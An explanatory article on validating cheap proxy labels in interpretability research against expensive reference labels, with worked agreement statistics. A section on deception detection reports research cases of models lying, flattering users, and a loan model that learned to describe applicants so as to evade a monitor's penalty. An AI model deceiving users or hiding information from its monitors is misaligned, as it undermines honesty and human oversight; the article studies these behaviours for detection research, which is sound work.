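# Using cheap proxy labels to scale up annotation for interpretability, and checking them against expensive labels

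## What a proxy label is and where interpretability uses one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it turns an input into an output. Researchers need large numbers of labels, such as a judgment of whether an answer is false, or a measurement of how much one part of the network contributes to a prediction. The labels they trust most take many hours of human work or a lot of computing time to produce. Researchers therefore label most of their data with a faster automatic substitute, called a proxy label, and compare it with the trusted label on a small sample.

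Suppose a team has 100,000 answers from a language model and wants to train a detector that flags the false ones from the model's internal state. Every answer needs a true-or-false label for training. The team can afford to have a person fact-check 200 answers, while a second language model can label all 100,000. The person's label is the reference label, the expensive label which the team uses to check the cheap one. It may be wrong too, since fact-checkers can misread sources. The second model's label is the proxy label. The 200 answers with both labels form the calibration set, which provides the team's direct evidence about the accuracy of the other 99,800 proxy labels.

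In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag hallucinations (plausible but false content) while a model is still writing, concentrating on invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with access to web search, picked out such items in long answers and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team trained the detectors on these labels, counting everything except "Supported" as a hallucination. This can overcount hallucinations, because a true but obscure date is counted as one if the search finds nothing. To check the labels, a human annotator independently labelled a random sample of 50 items, also using web search. The team also planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and ran the same labelling on those. Because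 the team already knew where the errors were, this check didn't need a fact-checker.

### The parts of a network that need labels

A language model computes its output in layers. For every piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. Some early work tried to interpret neurons one at a time. This is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

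Many researchers now work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations, in other words a particular weighted combination of neurons, that researchers treat as one unit. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train to rewrite each list of activations *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *Dz*

where the columns of *D* are the feature directions, *b* is a constant offset and *z* records how strongly each feature is active. Training rewards a close match to *h* and keeps most entries of *z* at zero, so only a few features are active on any one piece of text. Nothing in this objective concerns meaning. The autoencoder may return thousands of features without a name for any of them, and a person or another model has to describe each one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat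 such a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, to be tested on examples that played no part in writing it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The common linear version computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *c*), where *h* is the vector of activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *c*, and σ converts the result to a probability. The detector in the example would be a probe, with *p* the probability that an answer is false. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model relies on that information when it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this limit in its review of the method. Researchers also have to choose the property before they start, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, and in practice the training labels define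 it.

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to label or score items. Evaluators outside interpretability also use LLM judges. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), testing guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines the practice as using language models in place of human graders.

What researchers label depends on their approach. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers break a network into parts and label each part by what it does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept such as falsehood, label inputs according to that concept, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. Both approaches soon require more labels than people can produce by hand.

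### Three pairs of proxy and reference

In the running example, an LLM judge's verdict stands in for a human fact-check. For one of its labelling tasks, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) includes a check of about the same size, in which human annotators labelled 200 examples that Google's Gemini had already judged. The label here is a category and the item is a piece of text, so a person with enough time can usually determine the correct label from outside sources.

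Descriptions of features are harder to check, because no outside source lists what a feature means. The usual proxy is an explanation score, which automatically measures how well a text description predicts when a neuron or feature is active. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, one language model writes a description from passages that activate the feature, and another scores whether the description predicts activation on new passages. The reference label is the judgement of a person who reads the passages. People label only a small share of the features. In *DECODE* (2026), which sorts features by what went wrong in their automatic interpretation, individual experts labelled between 85 and 106 features by hand, and an automatic procedure extended the labels to the rest of a set of 16,384.

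Both the proxy and the expensive label can be computed without a human reader when researchers study which parts of a network cause a behaviour. Activation patching, which gives the expensive label, replaces one component's activation with that from another input and measures the change in output. It takes a separate intervention for each component on each prompt, so 10,000 neurons and 100 prompts require a million interventions. Attribution patching, the proxy, estimates all the effects on a prompt from one gradient calculation, so it needs only about a hundred calculations for the same neurons and prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small number of interventions to correct the remaining gradient estimates. Those interventions serve as a calibration set, with measurements in place of the fact-checker's labels. *Do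 Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also calls attribution patching the proxy and activation patching the ground truth.

The term "ground truth" slightly overstates what an intervention provides. An intervention measures exactly how the network responds to a particular change, but researchers choose the replacement input and how to measure the effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that activation patching can give different results under different choices. Calling the label a "reference" means only that researchers have decided to check other labels against it.

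### Four uses of labels and the errors each can tolerate

A proxy can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. For example, suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 answers are false. "False" is the positive label, and its base rate, the share of items that are positive by the reference label, is 20%. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it marks 60% of the false answers as false, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it marks 90% of the true answers as true. It correctly flags 12,000 false answers, misses the other 8,000, and mistakenly flags 8,000 true answers, so 16,000 of its labels are wrong.

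If the team only wants to estimate a rate, the share of answers that are false, this judge gives exactly the right result. It flags 20,000 answers, or 20%, because the false alarms happen to equal the misses. The general relation is

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

and it shows how fragile the agreement is. Give the same judge a batch in which 5% of answers are false and it flags 12.5% of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses sensitivity and specificity, estimated from human-labelled data, to undo this bias. An accurate overall rate is also weak evidence about single labels. A rule that ignored the answers and returned the average of the reference labels would do well on the rate too, a comparison that *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes in its audit of LLM judges. Rates for subgroups ask for more, because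 errors that cancel over the whole set may not cancel among, say, the medical questions. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, take up that harder problem.

A probe learns from the individual labels, and 40% of its examples of falsehood are wrong, because 8,000 of the 20,000 answers that the judge flagged are true. With a large training set, the probe may still learn the pattern that the correct labels share, provided the mistakes have nothing in common that shows in the activations. More data does not average out systematic error, which is proxy error that is mostly in one direction or depends on some property of the item. If the judge tends to mark answers false when they contain many dates, the probe will partly detect dates, and another 100,000 labels from the same judge will reinforce this.

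Scattered mistakes in the labels matter more when the labels are used to test a detector, because the detector is scored against them. A flawless detector would disagree with this judge on 16,000 answers and score 84% accuracy. More test items would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 100%. But if the detector is a probe trained on the same judge's labels, it gets credit for each of the judge's errors that it repeats, and its score can overstate how well it finds false answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies the automatic labels that researchers use to compare hallucination detectors.

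When researchers use a proxy to rank components or explanations, only the order matters. A gradient estimate that halves every effect would be badly wrong as a measurement, but it leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors that vary between components can change the ranking. Because researchers usually follow up only the top of a ranking, an estimate near zero for one important component may do more harm than a thousand small errors among components that nobody was going to examine.

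### Two meanings of calibration

Calibrating a proxy label means measuring its errors against reference labels and correcting for them. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), the researchers pick 32 conversations with human scores, then shift and rescale the judge's scores to match the human mean and spread. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also adjusts a judge's ratings without changing the judge, so researchers can reuse it as a fixed measuring instrument.

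In an older machine learning sense, calibration means that a judge's confidence scores match observed frequencies. For example, of the answers it rates 90% likely to be false, about nine in ten are false. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) has almost the same title as the work on conversations, but it aims for this older kind of calibration and trains a probe on the judge's own activations to predict whether its verdict is right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) builds on Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities.

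A judge can have well-calibrated confidence scores and still be a poor labeller. If 20% of the 100,000 answers are false, a judge that gives every answer a 20% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate the false answers from the true ones. A judge with very overconfident scores may still give yes-or-no verdicts that the team can use, once it has measured how often they are wrong. Checking the confidence scores and measuring the verdicts' error rate both normally require items whose correct label is already known.

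### The procedure in order

The steps below follow the team with 100,000 answers. With small changes they also fit explanation scores and gradient estimates.

1. Define the target. The team writes down what counts as false before anyone labels anything. Valjakka and colleagues show why with a distinction between answers that go beyond a short stored answer and answers that are factually wrong. If the stored answer is "Canberra" and the model adds, correctly, that Australia's parliament moved there in 1927, a judge that looks for support in the stored answer will mark the reply as a hallucination, and a fact-checker will not. The use belongs in the definition too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to name the quantity they are estimating and to treat the accuracy of one model and the gap between two models as separate tasks, because a correction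 that fits one model's answers may not fit another's.

2. Collect reference labels. The person checks a random sample of the same 100,000 answers. NAAIMES asks for human judgements on a representative sample, and 200 hand-picked easy cases would not meet that standard. At a base rate of 20%, a random 200 contains only about 40 false answers, which limits how precisely the team can measure sensitivity.

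3. Measure agreement. The judge labels the same 200 answers without access to the person's verdicts, and the team counts how often the two agree, separately for true and false answers. A judge that marked everything true would agree with the person about 80% of the time. If the team adjusts the judge's prompt along the way, it should keep some reference labels out of that work and report agreement on those. NAAIMES gives the same advice for evaluations in general.

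4. Look for systematic error. The team sorts the disagreements by direction, and by properties such as length, topic and the model that wrote the answer.

5. Correct. The team can rewrite the judge's instructions, or leave the labels as they are and correct the estimate that it draws from them. Prediction-powered inference, for instance, estimates a quantity from many proxy labels and subtracts the proxy's average error as measured on the calibration set. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take judge outputs as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb repairs such as combining several prompts.

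6. Scale. The judge labels the remaining answers, and the team records which items carry which kind of label. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a frank example of such a record. Its benchmark has human labels in 15 of 54 directories and, in the other 39, labels from a model that the authors had tuned to human scores. They state that results on most of the benchmark therefore measure agreement with that model.

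7. Check again. The 200 reference labels describe one judge, with one prompt, on one collection of answers. When the team changes the judge, or moves to answers from a new model or on new subjects, the error rates may change with it, and the person has to label a fresh sample.

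## Choosing the expensive label and checking that it deserves trust

Fact-checking the 200 answers is also a measurement, and it can go wrong. A label is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, for instance if a second fact-checker independently reaches the same verdict. It is valid if it measures the property the team wants to know about. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same outdated encyclopedia will agree almost every time, and both will mark true statements about recent changes as false. Their labels are reliable but not valid, because they measure agreement with the encyclopedia rather than truth.

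*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges keep their verdicts when an edit is irrelevant and change them when it matters. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some small edits to the claims, such as reordering clauses, should not change the verdict. Others should, such as widening "in this basin" to "in all basins" or deleting a "may". At matched settings, seven judges on average kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These judges would have passed a test of consistency alone. A team can run both tests on its human annotators.

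### How errors in the reference limit agreement

Suppose the fact-checker gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, at random, and the proxy is perfect. Of the 200 answers in the calibration set, 40 are false and 160 are true. The fact-checker wrongly marks 4 of the false answers as true and 16 of the true answers as false, so the proxy's labels match the fact-checker's on 180 answers, or 90%.

The breakdown by type looks worse. The reference labels 52 answers "false" and the proxy agrees on 36 of them, so the team measures a sensitivity of 69%, even though the proxy catches every false answer. The measured specificity is 97%. Sensitivity falls further because false answers are rare, so the 16 true answers that the reference mislabels make up a large share of the 52.

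For a proxy with accuracy *a* and a reference with error rate *e*,

agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The last term is there because two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no question match. The judge in the earlier example, with an accuracy of 84%, would agree with this fact-checker 77.2% of the time. If the team knows *e*, it can work backwards:

*a* = (agreement − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Both formulas assume that the proxy and the fact-checker make errors independently. If both rely on the same unreliable website, they will agree more often without being more accurate. If the fact-checker is wrong 10% of the time, agreement well above 90% would suggest that the proxy repeats the fact-checker's mistakes.

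A second fact-checker helps the team estimate the error rate *e*. Two people who each err independently on 10% of answers agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 82% suggests an error rate of about 10%. This estimate misses shared errors, so the two people with the outdated encyclopedia would seem to make almost no mistakes because they would agree on the same wrong answers.

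### Items on which competent raters differ

Competent raters can disagree about an item without either being mistaken, because the instructions allow more than one defensible verdict. This is called rating indeterminacy.

Chen and colleagues had this problem with their own annotators. Across 478 edited claims, pairs of the three annotators agreed 85.2% of the time on average. They disagreed much more over edits meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. This was partly because the model that wrote the edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The team filtered these phrases out, but agreement on the batch changed little, going from 60.1% to 57.2%. One annotator now judged that 32 of 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two thought almost none did. That annotator had agreed with the others on 87.7% of the main batch, so carelessness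 wasn't the cause. The problem was that the instructions hadn't specified whether naming a thing more precisely changes a sentence's claim. Chen and colleagues excluded these edits.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 answers in the calibration set are open to two readings, and the fact-checker picks either one with equal chance. A proxy that gives a defensible verdict on every answer will agree with the fact-checker on about 185 of them, or 92.5%, and the other 15 or so will look like proxy errors. Adding annotators doesn't solve this, because the majority verdict only shows which reading is more common among the people the team hired. A clearer definition may settle some items. For the others, the team can keep every annotator's verdict and count a match with any defensible one, although this doesn't penalize a proxy for switching between readings from one item to the next.

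### Ways to obtain a reference

Expert annotation suits properties that a person can establish by looking closely, but it is expensive. In the FAR.AI talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, the speaker estimates that a detailed search of one coding agent's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. Costs like this lead teams to use one expert and label few items. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, chose among five LLM judges by comparing them with one human annotator on about ten examples per category of lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the annotator on all ten examples of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user. A judge that agreed with the annotator only 75% of the time would match all ten in about 6% of such tests. Using a single annotator also leaves no way to estimate that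 person's error rate.

Using several annotators reduces random error. If three people each err independently on 10% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8%, so a perfect proxy could agree with it on 97.2% of answers, compared with 90% for a single annotator's labels. Adjudication achieves the same error rate for less money. Two people label everything and a third decides the 18% of answers on which they differ, which takes 2.18 labels per answer instead of 3. But the team can see where the first two people disagreed only if it keeps their original labels. Chen and colleagues had all three annotators label the full batch, which made the split over longer sentences visible.

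Seeded errors are mistakes that researchers plant in correct material, as Obeso and colleagues did to check their hallucination labels. A model can write thousands of them cheaply, but knowing where an edit was made doesn't show whether it changed the correct label. Of 288 edits that Chen and colleagues intended to change the verdict, human annotators confirmed 246. When the edit restated a single observation as a lasting property, they confirmed only 26 of 45. People therefore have to check at least a sample of the seeded errors. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case a proxy's sensitivity to them will overstate its sensitivity to natural errors.

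Researchers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on selected examples, to give it a chosen trait. They call the result a model organism, and the intended trait serves as the answer key. However, training can produce the right outputs without the intended trait. *Did you lie?*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe that the sky is green or learned the sentence as a reflex. In the study behind the post, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of model organisms and, for most, found little evidence of the beliefs that the models supposedly lie about. They offer 13 new model organisms, whose hidden beliefs they verified in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

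Counterfactual experiments rerun a model with one factor changed and count how often its behaviour changes. They measure a causal effect directly, without a human reader. However, they require many repeated responses and can only test causes that someone has thought of and can turn into an edit.

### Labels inherited from how an item was produced

Suppose the team asks a model to write 100 true answers and 100 false ones, then labels each answer by the instruction that produced it. Chen and colleagues call such labels "provenance-inherited" because they come from how an item was produced rather than from reading it.

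Every one of these labels may be correct, and the set may still be useless for checking a judge. If the instruction to write something false also leads to longer answers, a rule that counts words can recover the labels. High agreement then cannot show whether a judge checks facts or responds to length. Chen and colleagues propose a measure of this problem:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − best agreement by surface rules

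The surface rules use only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and the agreement measure corrects for chance. If people score 0.95 and a surface rule scores 0.93, a judge's score of 0.94 is nearly meaningless.

On one provenance-inherited dataset, a classifier that saw only surface features picked the correct response in 99.6% of pairs. On four public benchmarks, it was right in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, one of the four, restricts the length of preferred responses in an attempt to remove length as a clue, but choosing the shorter response is now right 59.7% of the time.

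The results don't entirely fit the theory. The most predictable public labels were MT-Bench's human votes, which should have been harder to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether their definition is incomplete or the voters' preferences were largely about length. They also haven't measured how much an inherited set inflates a judge's accuracy. That would require a second round of annotation, with people labeling shuffled single sentences without knowing where each came from.

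### Deception, where the reference is missing

Researchers often produce examples of deception by writing a scenario that encourages a model to lie, then labelling its response by comparing it with what the model says elsewhere. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this method does not produce the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve an outcome.

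The label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. An observer who knows that an animal wants food can often infer what it believes from where it goes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation are further statements. An observer can easily catch a model contradicting itself, but will find it much harder to tell which statement reflects its belief.

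One obstacle is that misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without any plan, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned to react to the name without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that evaluates loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. This might reflect a plan to hide information from the monitor or just a learned habit of description. Telling these apart would require changing the situation and seeing how the model responds.

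Role-play makes labelling harder still. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and also described the agent's posture and voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. They asked several models how plausible such prompts were, and most models found most MASK scenarios less plausible than system prompts (standing instructions) from real applications. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have made the models more suspicious.

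In another case, a user claims to be building a bioweapon, asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and demands a one-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. The wrong letter alone looks like deliberate deception, but revealing the aim defeats the point of deceiving the user. The behavior may have resulted from refusing while still following the one-letter instruction, or the model may not have been capable enough to maintain the deception.

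Prompts may also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and with the MASK prompts, simply asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false answer would be honest.

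Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds:

- Researchers could label statements that a model believes to be false and leave aside its intent. Such statements are easier to elicit, but someone still has to establish the belief and decide how to treat fiction.
- They could take labels from the chain of thought. An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence, but this method labels all unspoken deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector finds anything beyond the written plan.
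- They could fine-tune a known belief into a model, for instance by training it on documents about an invented world. They would then have to check that the belief took hold, which is the original problem again.
- They could study models that take actions, such as coding agents. An action can contradict a claim more convincingly than another sentence can, but natural settings offer many competing explanations.
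- They could hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may happen, but say that nobody can currently test it.

They don't think the difficulties are insurmountable, and they see the most promise in studying agents and learning how beliefs persist across contexts.

A lie-detection researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* agrees about the difficulties but defends the first workaround. The researcher argues that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that a detector of statements the model believes to be false would be valuable even if it didn't judge intent. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) also defines lying this way. Another commenter questions the distinction between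 deceiving and playing a deceiver, arguing that a human actor has a real personality to return to but it is unclear whether a language model does. For safety, this commenter says, it matters more whether the model would drop the role when the stakes became real. The defence of the first workaround is persuasive for plain facts that a model repeats under many phrasings. It is weaker for Gemini's claim to be Qwen, because the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

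The later experiment by Hopkins and colleagues suggests how much the labels can matter. The team collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case, which changed about 25% of the labels. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, 46% changed. The comparison with the human annotator did not include that category, so it can't show whether the new labels there were better. One problem with the original sycophancy labels was that they counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophantic, although a user's hint sometimes changed an answer at random.

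The team fine-tuned models to detect these lies and evaluated them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful response (0.5 is guessing). AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that appeared in training, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors may have learned surface patterns. Some of the "lies" may also have been reflexes or changes of belief, which a good lie detector should not flag. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels, and these labels make it difficult to separate the two explanations.

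### Testing explanations where the answer is available

Explanations of a model's behaviour raise a similar problem, since the true cause is usually unknown. But an explanation often implies what will happen if the prompt changes, and an experiment can check that. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) builds an evaluation on this idea. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were causing the error.

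The researchers automated this kind of investigation. A target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour. Opus then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses for each. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers one fixed yes-or-no question about every response, and the share of yes answers is the behaviour's rate. The researchers label the claim that an edit matters as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moves by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. Leaving those out is sensible because, for a behaviour that occurs half the time, chance alone gives the difference between two batches of 30 a standard error of about 13 points.

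An investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the target. To check reliability, another agent repeated each edit from its written description, and about 90% of the claims held up. The reference labels still depend on Sonnet's reading of the responses, so a systematic error in that reading would affect them.

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three interpretability tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true, either from the transcript alone or with a tool's help.

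| Information available to Opus 4.8 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 |
| Transcript and activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. The result was similar with GPT-5.5 as the predictor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually included references to both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never to the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only three.

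The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find hidden traits planted in model organisms. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual content in the activations that has no source in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. A tool's success on planted traits is therefore weak evidence that it can explain natural behaviour.

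Anyone who can run the model can answer the questions in this evaluation without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt and looking at the result. The tools are most useful where no such check exists, such as finding out whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should first try the tools on questions of the same form whose answers they can verify. Success would give some reason to trust a tool on the harder questions, and failure would be a reason to doubt it. The argument depends on how much overlap there is between the causes that prompt edits can reveal and the causes people want the tools to find. The tools were not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, so the evaluation's negative result does not extend to methods such as activation patching.

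## Measuring agreement before the proxy is used

Once the team has reference labels it trusts, it can compare the proxy with them item by item. Suppose the judge from the running example labels the 200 answers in the calibration set, and the fact-checker's verdicts are all correct. The judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, with "false" still as the positive label.

| | Fact-checker: false | Fact-checker: true | Total |
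|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: false | *a* = 24 | *b* = 16 | 40 |
| Judge: true | *c* = 16 | *d* = 144 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The usual measures of agreement for yes-or-no labels all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / 200 | 84% | How often the two labels match |
| Sensitivity | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 60% | Share of the false answers that the judge catches |
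| Specificity | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 90% | Share of the true answers that the judge leaves alone |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 60% | Share of the judge's flags that are correct |
| F1 | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 60% | Sensitivity and precision combined, ignoring *d* |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 75% | What agreement would be if half the answers were false |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.50 | How much more often the judge flags a false answer than a true one |
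| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.50 | How far agreement rises above chance, where 1 is perfect |

Agreement has to be counted item by item, because two sets of labels can have the same totals and still differ. The judge and the fact-checker each mark 40 answers false, but only 24 answers appear in both sets. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar effect when the same probes ran under different batch sizes and number formats, which change how a computer rounds its calculations. The change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because many changes cancelled out. About 0.08% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, compared with 12.9% where rounding had led the model to write different words. Khatri recommends reporting agreement example by example, and a team that reruns its judge on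 new software can do the same.

Youden's J shows how strongly the judge's output responds to the thing it is supposed to detect. The earlier formula for the share of flagged answers can be rewritten as

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + J × base rate

With a J of 0.5, a rise of 10 percentage points in the base rate increases the flagged share by only 5 points. With a J of zero, the judge flags the same share of answers however many are false, so no correction can recover the base rate from the judge's labels.

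Kappa corrects for the agreement two labellers would reach by chance. If the judge and the fact-checker each marked 20% of answers false at random, both would mark 4% of answers false and 64% true, so they would agree on 68%. Their actual agreement of 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%, so kappa is 0.50. Kappa equals J in this example only because the two mark the same number of answers false.

### The effect of the base rate

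A better judge, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, agrees with the fact-checker on 90% of answers whatever the base rate, and its J is always 0.80. But its kappa and precision change a great deal with the base rate.

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.24 | 16% |

In a collection of 10,000 answers of which 200 are false, the judge flags 180 of the false answers and 980 of the 9,800 true ones, so only 180 of its 1,160 flags are right. It agrees with the fact-checker on 90% of the collection. A rule that marked every answer true would agree on 98% but detect no false answers, and its kappa and J would both be zero.

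The low kappa at a 2% base rate correctly reflects that most of the positive labels are wrong. But it doesn't show that this judge is worse than one with a kappa of 0.60 on a balanced set, because the two kappas come from different base rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* supports using J to choose between judges partly for this reason. J measures how well a judge separates the two classes, while precision measures the share of positive labels in a particular collection that are correct, so a team usually needs both.

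J stays the same only if sensitivity and specificity do. When the false answers in a new collection are subtler than those in the calibration set, sensitivity falls, and J falls with it even if the base rate hasn't changed.

### Proxies that return a number

Explanation scores, gradient estimates and ratings on a scale need different measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line when proxy values are plotted against reference values. Spearman correlation, the most common rank correlation, replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the proxy and reference values.

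Suppose activation patching gives five components effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and two cheap methods estimate them.

| Estimates | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 20 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.6 |

The first method halves every effect, so it ranks them perfectly but has the larger error. The second reverses the order of the four small effects, yet its Pearson correlation is 0.96 because one large value dominates the calculation. Effects in neural networks are often this uneven, so a high Pearson correlation may be weak evidence of agreement on most components. This matters if the team plans to look beyond the largest one.

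Low correlation can also occur with small errors. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six language models with experts who rated summaries from 1 to 5. On one aspect, consistency, 89% of the human ratings were 5. Most of the models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, while the small model Mistral-v3 gave it nearly as often as the humans did. Across all four aspects, Mistral's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.12 with the human ratings, the lowest of the six, but it scored best on a measure based on distance from the human ratings. A judge that always answered 5 would also be close to the experts on consistency, but it could not identify the inconsistent summaries.

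If the reference is yes-or-no and the proxy is a score, the team has to choose a cut-off before it can fill in the two-by-two table. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. AUROC summarises how well the scores separate the two classes across all cut-offs, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the chosen cut-off is good.

### How precise the measurement is

An agreement of 84% on 50 items means 42 matches, and another random sample of 50 might easily have produced 38 or 46. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for percentages, including those from small samples. For an observed share *p* of *n* items, its two ends are

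[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 42 matches out of 50 it runs from about 71% to 92%.

Sensitivity is less certain still, because only the false answers count towards it. The table assumes a base rate of 20%.

| Items in the calibration set | Interval for 84% agreement | False answers among them | Interval for 60% sensitivity |
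|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% to 92% | 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 200 | 78% to 88% | 40 | 45% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 82% to 86% | 200 | 53% to 67% |

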